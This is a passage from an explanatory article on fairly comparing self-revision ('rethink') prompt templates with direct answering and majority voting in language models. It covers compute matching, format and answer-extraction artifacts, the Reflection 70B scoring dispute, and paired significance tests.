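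*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that gives revision a better chance of helping. The model revises a solution with the same prompt at temperature zero until it reproduces the solution word for word. More revision can't change anything after that, so the program starts a new solution, and at the end it takes a vote among all the solutions. Stopping at that point avoids wasted revisions, since 49% of first revisions changed nothing.

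When both were given equal computing, including what was used for reading, the method matched a plain majority vote on three of five maths tests and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. Revision used so much of the computing that the method collected only about a sixth as many votes. A cruder version, which kept revising each solution until it reached the computing limit, got worse as the limit rose, with accuracy on MATH-500 falling from 79.3% to 59.0%.

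Bilal and colleagues also found a good predictor of whether their method would beat voting. They subtracted the number of answers that revision made wrong from the number it corrected, and divided the result by the number of revisions. Their method beat voting by 1.3 points on average when this net repair was above 0.25%, but lost by 8.7 points when it was negative. A developer can measure net repair on a small set of questions with known answers before running a full comparison.

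Their two best results for revision came from fixing the format of the answers rather than the reasoning. With Gemma 4, revision beat voting by 7.0 and 14.5 points, but only 37% to 41% of the first answers were in the required box, compared with 98% to 100% after revision.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested reasoning models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and also found that independent answers did better than revised ones. The advantage was clearest for Qwen3 and the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For revision, the plain request "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems and improve its answer. Showing the model only its latest attempt worked slightly better than showing it all of them. These two findings about revision support the design of Multi-round Thinking, but the overall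 result favors independent answers.

### When revision wins

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) makes the strongest claim for revision. It compared three, six or nine successive attempts, each building on the last, with the same number of independent attempts. Successive attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons across five open models and three tests. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems with six successive attempts and 9 with six independent ones.

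The gap may reflect the way they matched the token budgets. Each attempt could use up to 4,096 tokens, which is short for AIME. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller reasoning model, averaged nearly 11,000 tokens before its first answer on AIME 2024 problems. Sharma and Chopra left invalid answers out of the vote, so an independent attempt that reached the limit before giving an answer didn't count. A successive attempt began with the previous reasoning and an instruction to continue the analysis, so the model could finish an incomplete solution. Six successive attempts could therefore produce one solution of up to 24,576 tokens, while each independent attempt was limited to 4,096.

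This explanation is an inference, since Sharma and Chopra don't report how many attempts the limit cut off. It fits Qwen3-235B's results on AIME 2024, where more independent attempts didn't help. The model solved 13 problems with three attempts and 12 with six or nine. The explanation also fits the smaller differences on graduate-level science questions, where successive attempts led by at most 14.6 points. A fairer test would give both methods the same total budget but let each independent attempt finish.

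*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites this result as a reason to compare methods at equal compute. In such a comparison, it found that SubthoughtReasoner, which regenerates answers from intermediate points in a reasoning trace, did not consistently improve on a majority vote.

The case for revision is stronger when the model has been trained to revise. *PAG* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to check and correct its own answers. On MATH-500, a vote among eight answers, each corrected once, beat a vote among 64 independent answers. Even if a correction takes as much computing as a new answer, the first vote used only as much as 16 answers would. SCoRe had shown a similar advantage over independent sampling with 32 replies per problem. The contrast with Mirzaei's results suggests that revision can be a good use of computing once a model has learned to do it, though the methods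 and models also differ in other ways.

Revision can also beat one long chain of reasoning. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from Self-Refine, gave OpenAI's o3-mini a budget of about 49,000 tokens on AIME 2024. One long chain scored 76.9%, and repeated revision of a single answer scored 81.5%. A third method scored 86.7% by writing several drafts in parallel, condensing them into short notes and using the notes to write a new answer.

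The 49,000-token budget limits waiting time, since it counts only the path to the final answer. It leaves out discarded drafts, and the third method wrote far more text in total. In another test, where both methods used 442,000 tokens in total, the third method scored 90.6% and repeated revision scored 90.4%. The parallel drafts hardly improved accuracy, but they shortened the path the user had to wait for to 172,000 tokens. The experiments compare revision with a single chain of reasoning, so they don't show whether a vote among independent answers would have done as well.

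Either voting or revision can be faster. The independent answers used for voting can all be generated at once if enough hardware is free, while each revision has to wait for the one before. Bilal and colleagues ran voting in only four parallel streams, and their own method checked repeated text in blocks instead of regenerating it one token at a time. Their method then took a median of 78.5 seconds per MATH-500 question on one graphics processor, compared with 176.5 for voting, with the same accuracy. When they limited both methods to the same number of sequential steps, voting reached the same accuracy with less than half the computation. Anyone who claims that two methods used equal resources should therefore specify whether they mean tokens written, all tokens, computation or time.

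### Methods that combine revision and voting

Many methods now sample several answers, revise them and take a vote, which makes it easy to credit revision with a gain that came from voting. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) describes one such procedure. In each round, the model continues its reasoning on every answer, criticises the result and writes a correction. With four starting answers and two rounds, that makes 4 + (4 × 2 × 3) = 28 calls. Comparing the final result with a vote among four unrevised answers would show whether the revisions helped. If the calls are of similar length, a vote among 28 independent answers would test whether revising works better than using the same amount of computation to sample more answers.

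*Learning to Refine* (2025) makes the first of these comparisons for methods where the model reads several candidate answers and writes a new one. Its measure, the refinement gap, is the difference between the new answer's accuracy and that of a majority vote over the same candidates. This is a better measure than the gain over a single answer, but it doesn't account for the extra computation needed to read the candidates and write another solution.

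Self-consistency is a suitable comparison only when a program can match the answers, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two good essays will differ in wording, and two correct programs may look nothing alike. For code, a developer can run tests on a revised program and on several independent ones, provided both methods have the same access to the test results. For prose, raters who don't know which text is which can compare the revised draft with the best of several fresh drafts produced with the same total compute. If the model chooses the best fresh draft, that total should include the compute it uses to choose.

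## How can text processing create a false gain?

If a program processes the replies to two templates differently, one template can score higher on a benchmark without producing better answers. Rethink templates are especially prone to this problem because their replies are longer and often contain several answers. A second call also gives the model another chance to write its answer in a form the program can read.

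### From question to score

Suppose a team compares a direct template with a rethink template on the earlier yogurt question, whose answer is 75 dollars. The table gives invented examples of differences that could arise at each stage. All of them would be easy to introduce by accident.

| Stage | Difference between the templates | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format and system prompt | Only the rethink template has a system instruction to reason carefully | The instruction raises the score, and the check gets the credit |
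| Examples | The rethink template includes a solved problem with a correctly filled answer tag | The model learns how to present its answer |
| Context or image preparation | The review call gets a sharper photo of the price list | The model can now read the price |
| Length limit | The draft and the review may each use 500 tokens, while the direct answer gets 500 in total | The review finishes a sum that the draft had to abandon |
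| Tag removal | The program leaves the draft in the rethink reply | It may take the draft's 37.50 as the answer |
| Answer extraction | The program takes the last number in the direct reply, "75 dollars for 30 days" | It reads the answer as 30 |
| Grading | The grader accepts "75" but not "$75.00" | A right answer counts as wrong |

Chat formats, examples, context and length limits can change what the model writes, while tag removal, answer extraction and grading only change how the program scores it. Any of these settings or steps can favour either template.

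### Chat formats and system prompts

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on the same maths problems with four prompt formats. The first contained only the question. The second used Qwen's chat format, with an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. The third included four worked examples. The fourth used the format from DeepSeek's R1 work, which asks for reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another. The table shows averages over five maths tests.

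| What the model received | 1.5B model, average | 7B model, average | 7B model, right on MATH500 (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1% | 38.2% | 345 |
| Qwen's chat format | 24.2% | 26.5% | 253 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% | 308 |
| R1's tagged format | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 345 MATH500 problems from the bare questions and none with R1's tags. It still had its mathematical ability, but the scores alone don't show whether it stopped solving the problems or wrote its answers in a form the program missed. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen trained these models on questions followed directly by their answers, which would make a bare question the most familiar input. The R1 format helped Llama and DeepSeek base models, which more often continued the text of the question instead of answering it when the format was absent, so no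 format is neutral for all models.

R1's format closely resembles a tagged rethink template. A team that compared such a template with a plain prompt on Qwen2.5-Math could mistake a loss caused by the tags for evidence that rethinking is useless.

A prompt format that lowers a model's starting score can make the gain from training look larger. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with the tagged format, Qwen's format and no format. With suitable training questions, all three versions reached an average of about 40%. That is a gain of about 32 points over the starting score with the tagged format, but only about 7 over the starting score with no format. Much of the 32-point gain was recovery of performance lost to the tagged format.

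This may affect one of the training results described earlier. S2R raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 51.0% to 84.4%. The starting score is close to the 50.6% in the table for Qwen's chat format. The gain would be about 15 points instead of 33 if measured from the 69.0% the model got with no format.

Larger base models are also sensitive to format. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that the scores of Qwen2.5-32B-Base changed significantly with the prompt template.

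The choice of tags seems to matter less once a model has learned a tagged format. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of reasoning markers for OpenThinker-7B, a model they had trained on examples of written reasoning. They describe the results as roughly equivalent, and scores on four of six tests differed by less than 1.5 points, including 84.4% against 83.8% on MATH500. But on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, accuracy was 41.8% with one kind and 33.6% with the other, a difference of about 42 of 511 problems. Chance may explain part of this, but the gap is larger than most of the gains reported for rethink methods.

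System prompts can have even larger effects. Guha and colleagues tested a version of Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which has one system prompt that turns reasoning on and another that turns it off. Removing the "on" prompt raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 61.3% to 70.0% and left accuracy on MATH500 almost unchanged. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 55.9% to 23.2%, about what random guessing among four options would give. A team that tested only one of these benchmarks could reach a very different conclusion depending on which one it chose.

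The "off" prompt often failed to turn reasoning off, and 1,681 of 3,127 replies still began with the marker that opens a reasoning section. An instruction can also suppress more reasoning than intended. In *Post-Reasoning* (2026), the baseline prompt for Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode asked for an answer without reasoning, and the model left its reasoning section empty on 78% of problems from AMC 8, a school maths competition. The paper acknowledges that part of the gain over this baseline reflects the instruction. The forced baseline avoids uncertainty about how much reasoning a direct answer contains.

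### Examples and context

Base models usually need worked examples in the prompt because they have learned to continue text, not to answer questions. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* lists the standard number of examples as five for MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and eight for GSM8K. Examples show a model how to format its answer as well as how to solve the problem. If only the rethink template includes them, it may score higher because the scoring program can read more of its answers.

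The way a prompt marks off its context can also affect accuracy. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about the next token in a text. They tried seven prompts that differed in their instructions and in how they marked the text to be continued. Before training, accuracy ranged from 3.0% with the worst prompt to 6.0% with the best.

How the evaluators obtained the prediction mattered much more. On the easiest of three sets of tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was right 41.6% of the time when they took its most likely next token, but only 3.3% of the time when it had to reason first and put its prediction in a box. After training on the reasoning version, it reached 45.1%, almost 42 points above its earlier score with reasoning but only 3.5 points above its score without reasoning.

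### Length limits and tags

A rethink step makes replies longer, so a length limit that rarely cuts off direct answers may cut off many revisions. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made a small reasoning model less likely to produce words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Its replies to MATH500 problems became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with little change in accuracy. The share of failures the paper attributed to excessive reflection or cut-off replies fell from 86% to 37%. Some of the apparent harm from long checking may therefore come from replies reaching the length limit.

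When each call has its own limit, a second call can create a false gain by letting the model finish work that the first limit interrupted. This could have happened in Zhang's test of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, where almost half of the drafts came from interrupted reasoning.

When a reply reaches the token limit, evaluators can either mark it wrong or make the model answer from what it has written so far. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) forced an answer only for its NoThinking baseline, in which the prompt supplies an already finished reasoning section. That baseline also had its own limit of 10,000 tokens. Forcing an answer could help the baseline, and a smaller limit than the other methods had could hurt it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the reasoning.

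Tag removal can go wrong even when a model follows its format. Some chat formats put the opening reasoning tag in the prompt, so the model's reply contains only the closing tag. A program that looks for a complete pair in the reply will find no reasoning section and may treat all the text as the answer. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes ThinkPack, a tool that works out the expected tags from a model's chat format and allows for a missing opening tag. If ThinkPack can't recognise the format, the user has to specify the tags.

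Such an error is more likely to affect the score with a rethink template than with a direct answer, because the leftover text contains a draft answer that the program may score.

### How the program finds and grades an answer

The choice of answer extractor can change a score by more than most revision methods do. Guha and colleagues trained two models on differently filtered sets of examples, then scored both models with two extractors, the standard one for the MATH benchmark and Hugging Face's Math-Verify.

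| Filter for the training examples | MATH500, standard program | MATH500, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| A language model judged the answers | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| Math-Verify checked the answers | 55.0% | 82.2% |

The second model's score rose by 27.2 points, or 136 problems, when the program changed. Its gap to the first model shrank from 29.4 points to 6.8. Math-Verify had also filtered the second model's training examples, so that model may have learned to write answers in forms that Math-Verify parses well.

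Using the same extractor for two templates doesn't make the comparison fair if the templates lead the model to write answers in different forms. The same is true of a draft and its revision.

### Splitting a gain into content and format

Chen and colleagues propose a way to measure this problem when a model revises its own answers. An answer is parseable if the extractor can read it. Scoring programs normally count an unparseable answer as wrong, so a revision can raise the score just by making an answer parseable. The researchers sort the questions into four groups, according to whether the program could read the answer before revision, after revision, both times or neither time. The change in accuracy is then

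change in accuracy = content part + format gain − format loss

The content part is the number of repairs minus the number of harms, divided by the total number of questions. It counts repairs and harms only on questions with parseable answers both times. The format gain is the share of all questions where the answer became parseable and was right, and the format loss is the share where a right answer became unparseable. Questions whose answers were unparseable both times add nothing.

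Suppose a model revises its answers to 200 questions:

| When the answer is parseable | Questions | Change in right answers | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after revision | 170 | 4 repaired, 5 spoiled: −1 | −0.5 |
| Only after revision | 24 | 18 newly counted: +18 | +9.0 |
| Only before revision | 6 | 4 no longer counted: −4 | −2.0 |
| Total | 200 | +13 | +6.5 |

The score rises by 6.5 points, although revision did slightly more harm than good where both answers can be compared. An ordinary count would give 22 repairs and 9 harms, and these numbers would determine the repair and harm rates. A gate designed from those rates would have to predict formatting failures as well as mistakes.

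A format gain can still be useful, since software can't use an answer it can't parse. But a clearer format instruction or a better extractor may produce the same gain without a second call to the model.

### Results from 29 combinations

Chen and colleagues applied the split to 29 combinations of model, test and review prompt. They used four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Google's Gemma-4-12B, all with reasoning mode off. The tests covered maths, coding, general knowledge and multiple-choice questions, mostly with 200 to 400 questions each. Each model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, then reviewed the answer up to twice. The table shows some of the results in percentage points.

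| Model and test | Change in accuracy | Content part | Format gain | Format loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MATH | +10.3 | 0 | 10.2 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC | −4.0 | −4.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

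The largest gains came almost entirely from format. In 12 of the 29 combinations, at least 5% of first answers could not be parsed. In those 12, the format effect was larger than the content part by a median of 5.5 points.

The models with 4 billion or more parameters rarely changed a parseable answer, except on coding problems and TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. On TriviaQA, revision seemed to fix some wrong answers. The two smallest models changed their answers much more often, usually for the worse. On the three tests given to all four Qwen models, the median share of parseable answers changed was 11.5% for the two smaller models and 0.5% for the two larger ones.

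The researchers also checked whether a strict grader caused the pattern. The original grader for MATH compared text, so they replaced it with one that recognises equivalent algebra. For Qwen3.5-4B, the new grader accepted 92 of the 326 answers that the old one had rejected. The content part stayed the same, because the old grader had been equally strict with drafts and revisions. A grader can therefore score answers very inaccurately without distorting the effect of revision, as long as it errs equally on both.

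### How a prompt change reversed the effect

Chen and colleagues found the problem by accident. Their first prompts showed the answer format with a placeholder in brackets, and models sometimes copied the placeholder instead of filling it in. The review prompt also encouraged the model to redo the whole problem, so the model often ran out of tokens before giving an answer. The team replaced the placeholder with a sample number, asked for a brief review and raised the token limits.

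In four of the eight combinations of model and test run with both sets of prompts, the apparent effect of revision changed direction. The table shows these four. The format figure is the gain minus the loss, and the content figure is the total minus the format figure.

| Model and test | Original prompts: total | Format | Content | New prompts: total | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
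| Qwen3.5-0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 | −10.3 | +1.3 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −6.5 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | −5.3 | −5.7 | +0.4 | +8.0 | +10.3 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | −3.7 | +4.4 | −4.0 | +0.7 | −4.7 |

Revision looked harmful with the original prompts because many revised answers could not be parsed, and helpful with the new prompts because more of the remaining parsing failures were in the first answers. In the GSM8K rows, the part of the measured effect due to the answers' content hardly changed between the two sets of prompts.

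The ARC row doesn't fit this explanation, because the format effect improved while the content part fell by about nine points. The original extractor for multiple-choice questions could take any stray letter in an unfinished reply as the answer, so the +4.4 may include answers the model never gave. A new prompt can also change how a model reasons, and this comparison can't rule that out.

A smaller experiment changed only the review request. When Qwen3.5-4B reviewed its MMLU answers, two requests for a brief check raised accuracy by 10.5 and 11.0 points, while a request to work through the problem again lowered it by 1.0 point. In all three cases, the part of the change due to content was between −0.5 and 0 points. Without separating out that part, the results would look like strong evidence that brief reviews improve reasoning.

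### Rereading the same replies

If an answer becomes parseable after revision, the model may have already had the right answer, or it may have found it during the review. To help separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues left the text of the first and revised replies in 14 of the combinations unchanged and added a phrase such as "Final answer (a single letter):" to each one. They then let the model produce only a valid letter or, for GSM8K, only the characters needed to write a number, which made every answer parseable.

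For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the gain from revision fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. The content part was 0.8, so the constrained answers closed this share of the gap between the original result and the content part:

1 − (5.3 − 0.8) / (14.5 − 0.8) = 67%

The median was 71%. The paper says this covers eight combinations in which at least 8% of first answers were unparseable, but its table lists only six, and 71% is their median. For Qwen3.5-0.8B on MMLU, a gain of 2.0 points became a loss of 1.7.

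After this procedure, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models still gained about five points on MMLU, although their content parts were close to zero. The content part may miss real repairs to answers that could not be parsed at first. The added phrase may also give the model another chance to choose an answer, as well as revealing one. If the first reply stopped before the reasoning was complete, the model has to guess a letter, while the revised reply may contain a finished solution. The improvement would then be real, but it would come from the extra room to finish the reasoning rather than from finding a mistake.

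In a test that used less compute than the full review, the model continued its unfinished first reply from the added words "Therefore, my final answer is". For Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K with the original prompts, this gave the right answer for 63.5% of the unparseable drafts, compared with about 19% for the full review. But on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the review recovered more right answers than the short continuation, so reviewing seems to have done more than fix the format there.

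### A published prompt and two larger models

The researchers used the same split when they reran the confidence-based "If-or-Else" procedure, which prompts the model for a final decision if its reviewed answer differs from its first. In the original test, GPT-3.5's reported accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.9% to 77.1% after the review and to 78.5% after the decision.

Chen and colleagues used the published wording and extraction rule with 400 GSM8K questions. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy went from 81.8% to 81.5% after the review and stayed there after the decision. Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 89.5% to 85.5% after the review and recovered to 88.2% after the decision. Changes in content accounted for 0 and +0.5 points respectively, so the small overall losses came from format. The procedure marks the answer with pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings, so the extractor could confuse the two.

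This shows that the procedure doesn't transfer well to these models, but the GPT-3.5 result could still be correct. Nobody can now repeat that test because OpenAI has retired the model version it used.

The largest format effects came from two much bigger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Revision appeared to raise accuracy by 8.0 to 27.5 points in five tests, but the content part of the gain was zero in all five. In two of them, a few parseable answers changed, but revision corrected as many as it made wrong.

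These results are weak evidence about revision in large models. Between 22% and 49% of first answers were unparseable. In the test with the 27.5-point gain, only 51% of the 153 questions had parseable answers both times, so the zero result is based on about 78 questions. The service that offered free access to Hy3 withdrew it before the researchers could finish. The replies probably hit the token limit, and a test with a higher limit might give a different result.

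### How far the split can be trusted

The content part is an exact count, but it may not be the true effect of revision on reasoning. Revision itself partly determines which questions have two parseable answers. Those questions may also be easier than the rest, because long solutions to hard problems are more likely to run out of space. In the 200-question example, if all 18 newly parseable right answers were real repairs, the effect of revision would be +8.5 points before counting any losses from format. If none were, and the four lost answers were real harms, the effect would be −2.5 points.

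Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and several others. They hadn't registered their analysis publicly, and they chose some rules after seeing results. One rule excluded any combination in which at least 25% of answers couldn't be parsed before or after revision. They also adjusted the program that read the short continuations after noticing it missed some answers. The contrast between small and larger Qwen models uses only one model of each size, so it doesn't show a general effect of scale.

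The main result is still convincing for the models tested. Changing the prompt, continuing unfinished replies and forcing a readable answer all suggested that format had a large effect, and the third test kept the original reasoning fixed. Anyone reporting a gain from revision should at least give the share of answers that could be parsed before and after it. A team can find out whether a gain comes from the template or the text processing by testing each of two templates with each of two kinds of processing.

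### Reflection 70B

Reflection 70B shows how a scoring error can make a rethink template look more successful than it is. Matt Shumer, head of the startup OthersideAI, released the model in September 2024, calling it the world's best open model. It was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, further trained on artificial examples from another startup, Glaive AI.

The model wrote its reasoning in a "thinking" tag, criticised it in a "reflection" tag nested inside it, and put the final answer in an "output" tag. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reproduces examples from the launch, including one in which the model first names Venus as the planet closest to the sun, then corrects this to Mercury. Such examples show that a model can follow the format, but not that it corrects more wrong answers than it makes right answers wrong.

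Outside evaluators soon had trouble reproducing the scores. About a month later, Sahil Chaudhary, Glaive AI's founder, published a review of what had happened. VentureBeat (2024) reports that he found a bug in how the evaluation code handled responses from an external service, and that the bug had inflated some results, including those for MATH and GSM8K.

| Test | Score at launch | Revised score |
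|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| IFEval | 90.13% | 87.63% |
| HumanEval | 91% | 89.02% |
| GPQA | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| MMLU | 89.9% | 90.94% |

The four-point drop on GSM8K raises the number of wrong answers among the 1,319 test problems from about 11 to 63. The original score should have prompted a check of the scoring code. DailyAI's *Is Reflection 70B the most powerful open-source LLM or a scam?* points out that some of GSM8K's official answers are wrong. A model would have to give some of the same wrong answers to score above 99%.

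Independent tests didn't settle how good the model was. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that the first public version did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave the company private access to a model that did better, but it couldn't confirm which model it was testing. According to The Decoder, a later public version again did much worse than the private one. Users accused the developers of secretly passing requests to Anthropic's Claude, which Chaudhary denied.

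Chaudhary released the model, training data and evaluation code, but doubts remained. He had stated that all but two of the original scores had been reproduced. Yuchen Jin, whose company had hosted the model, objected that at least four had changed. In October 2024, Shumer said that the model had not reached the scores reported at launch, and he was still trying to reproduce the revised ones.

Even if the revised scores are right, they combine the effects of the new training data, the written reasoning and the reflection step, so they don't show how much the reflection step helped.

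## How is a fair comparison of two templates run?

A team comparing two templates first has to decide whether to test the rethink step itself or the whole package a user would run, with its own prompt, settings and answer extraction. The results can differ because, for instance, a rethink step might not improve the model's reasoning, while the answer tag that comes with it makes the package more useful to other software.

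To measure the effect of asking the model to check its answer, the team runs the same template with and without that request and processes both sets of replies identically. Any difference in scores then comes from the request, the extra text it leads the model to write, or chance.

Identical processing can make a comparison of whole packages (each a template plus its processing) unfair, since a length limit that suits direct answers may cut off revisions. To compare packages, the team gives each template the best processing it can reasonably find and counts any extra computing against it. Both templates need equal tuning, on questions that aren't in the final test. Suppose ten wordings of a rethink prompt are equally good, but chance moves each measured score by about 2 points. The highest-scoring one will then look about 3 points better than it is. A team that tried ten rethink prompts and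 only one direct prompt could mistake those 3 points for a real gain, but the difference would disappear on new questions.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, makes a similar distinction for AI agents. It considers standardized software good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best models can do.

### A two-by-two test

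Suppose a team has improved its text processing with clearer format instructions and a better answer extractor. It runs both templates with the old processing and again with the new.

| | Processing A | Processing B | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct template | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| Rethink template | 62% | 69% | 7 points |
| Gain from rethink template | 2 points | 3 points | |

If the team had run only the direct template with processing A and the rethink template with processing B, it would have reported a gain of 9 points. When both templates use the same processing, the gain is 2 or 3 points. The other 6 or 7 come from better processing, which would have helped the direct template almost as much.

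The 2 or 3 points still include whatever the written reasoning adds, so they aren't the effect of the rethink step alone.

The gain from the rethink template is one point larger with processing B than with processing A, a difference that could easily be chance. If the difference were 10 points, the template would have no single effect, and the team would have to state which processing it used to get the gain it reports.

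Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAER*, needed a test like this because they had changed two things at once. Their extractor was rejecting valid answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, so they replaced it and also gave the model clearer formatting instructions. The share of readable answers rose to 100%, but they couldn't tell which change was responsible. They tested all four combinations of old and new extractor with old and new instructions, first on 64 GSM8K problems and then on 512 new ones. The table shows how many of the 512 answers were marked correct under each combination.

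| | Old extractor | New extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 396 | 439 |
| Prompt with format instruction | 433 | 435 |

With the old extractor, the format instruction seemed to add 37 right answers, or 7.2 points. With the new one, there were four fewer right answers when the instruction was included. Someone who changed both together would have seen right answers rise from 396 to 435 and might well have credited the prompt, although the new extractor alone did slightly better. The instruction also appeared to help with the old extractor and hurt with the new one in the smaller test, but 64 problems were too few to rule out chance.

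### When only one template needs a step

Before a program extracts the answer from a tagged rethink reply, it has to remove the draft and the check, whereas a direct reply has nothing to remove. Running the tag remover on both would not make their processing equivalent, because a bug in it could affect only the rethink template.

A better solution is to add the same neutral answer probe to replies from both templates, such as "Therefore, my final answer is", which Chen and colleagues added to unfinished replies. The program leaves each reply whole and scores only the few tokens the model writes after the probe. For the yogurt question, the model would probably repeat the 75 after a direct reply of "75". After a tagged reply, it would have to repeat the final 75 rather than the draft's 37.50. The extractor processes the same kind of short text in both cases, and no tags need removing.

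The probe also needs to be tested, to check that it reads answers without changing them. Chen and colleagues ran theirs on 40 replies whose answers the extractor could already read, and required it to reproduce at least 90% of those answers.

Even a good probe gives the model another chance to choose its answer, so a paper should report the scores with and without it. If the rethink template leads by 3 points without the probe and by 1 point with it, much of the lead probably came from how the program extracted the answers. A team can also score every reply strictly and leniently, as Ariel and colleagues did. In their study, human raters agreed with 98.1% of the answers that only the lenient scoring accepted.

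If the rethink template uses a second call to the model, the direct template can use one too. After the direct answer, the program can ask the model to state its final answer again, without asking it to look for mistakes. The model then has the same second chance to write a readable answer under both templates.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

Suppose the team runs both templates with processing B on 1,000 new questions. The direct template gets 690 right and the rethink template gets 710. Both are right on 650 questions and both are wrong on 250. That leaves 60 questions that only the rethink template gets right and 40 that only the direct template gets right. These 60 and 40 correspond to the repairs and harms in the earlier table of four outcomes, except that the two answers to each question now come from separate runs.

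The gain is (60 − 40) / 1,000, or 2 points. Its standard error, which is roughly how far the result would typically move with a different 1,000 questions of the same kind, is

standard error = √(repairs + harms − (repairs − harms)² / n) / n = √(100 − 0.4) / 1,000

or about 1.0 point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from just above 0 to just under 4 points.

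If the team ignored the fact that both templates answered the same questions, it would treat the scores as two independent samples at about 70% accuracy. The standard error would then be √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 2.0 points, and the interval would run from about −2 to +6. The same replies would look inconclusive. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general relation between the two calculations:

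paired error² = error₁² + error₂² − 2 × correlation × error₁ × error₂

The correlation, 0.76 here, measures how much the two templates succeed and fail on the same questions. A hard question tends to be hard under both templates, so pairing removes much of the variation due to difficulty. It requires only keeping the result for each question.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar (1947) introduced in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, uses only the disagreements. If the templates were equally good, each of the 100 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

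(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the result just passes the usual threshold, with a p-value of 0.046. Many researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does. That gives a value of 3.61 and a p-value of 0.057, which just misses the threshold. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour a compromise called the mid-p version, which gives a p-value of 0.046 here. The team should choose a version before it sees the results, but if significance depends on that choice, the evidence is borderline.

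A test can also be too small to find a real gain. Hu and colleagues estimate the smallest gain that a paired test would detect four times out of five as

2.8 × √(share of questions on which the templates disagree / number of questions)

The table applies this to a disagreement rate of 10%, as in the example.

| Test | Questions | Smallest gain it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 6.3 points |
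| MATH500 | 500 | 4.0 points |
| The example above | 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.4 points |

If the true gain were 2 points, a test with 1,000 questions would miss it about half the time, and the team would need nearly 2,000. The trained methods described earlier beat their baselines by 1.4 to 4.5 points on average, so a single benchmark of ordinary size could easily miss such gains. AIME 2024 is far too small, because at the same rate of disagreement the templates would differ on three of its 30 problems, and all three would favour the same template by chance a quarter of the time.

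These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same passage aren't, and neither are versions of the same question in different languages. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Comparing more templates also raises the chance of a false positive. Five templates make ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses this by fitting one statistical model to all the scores. A simpler precaution is to name the main comparison in advance.

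### Running each template more than once

A model can give different answers to the same question, so some of the 100 disagreements might have appeared even if the team had run one template twice. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise, and the average then counts as one result. Hu and colleagues ran three versions of a trained model on 256 problems and rightly did not treat the 768 results as independent, because a problem that is hard for one version is likely to be hard for the others.

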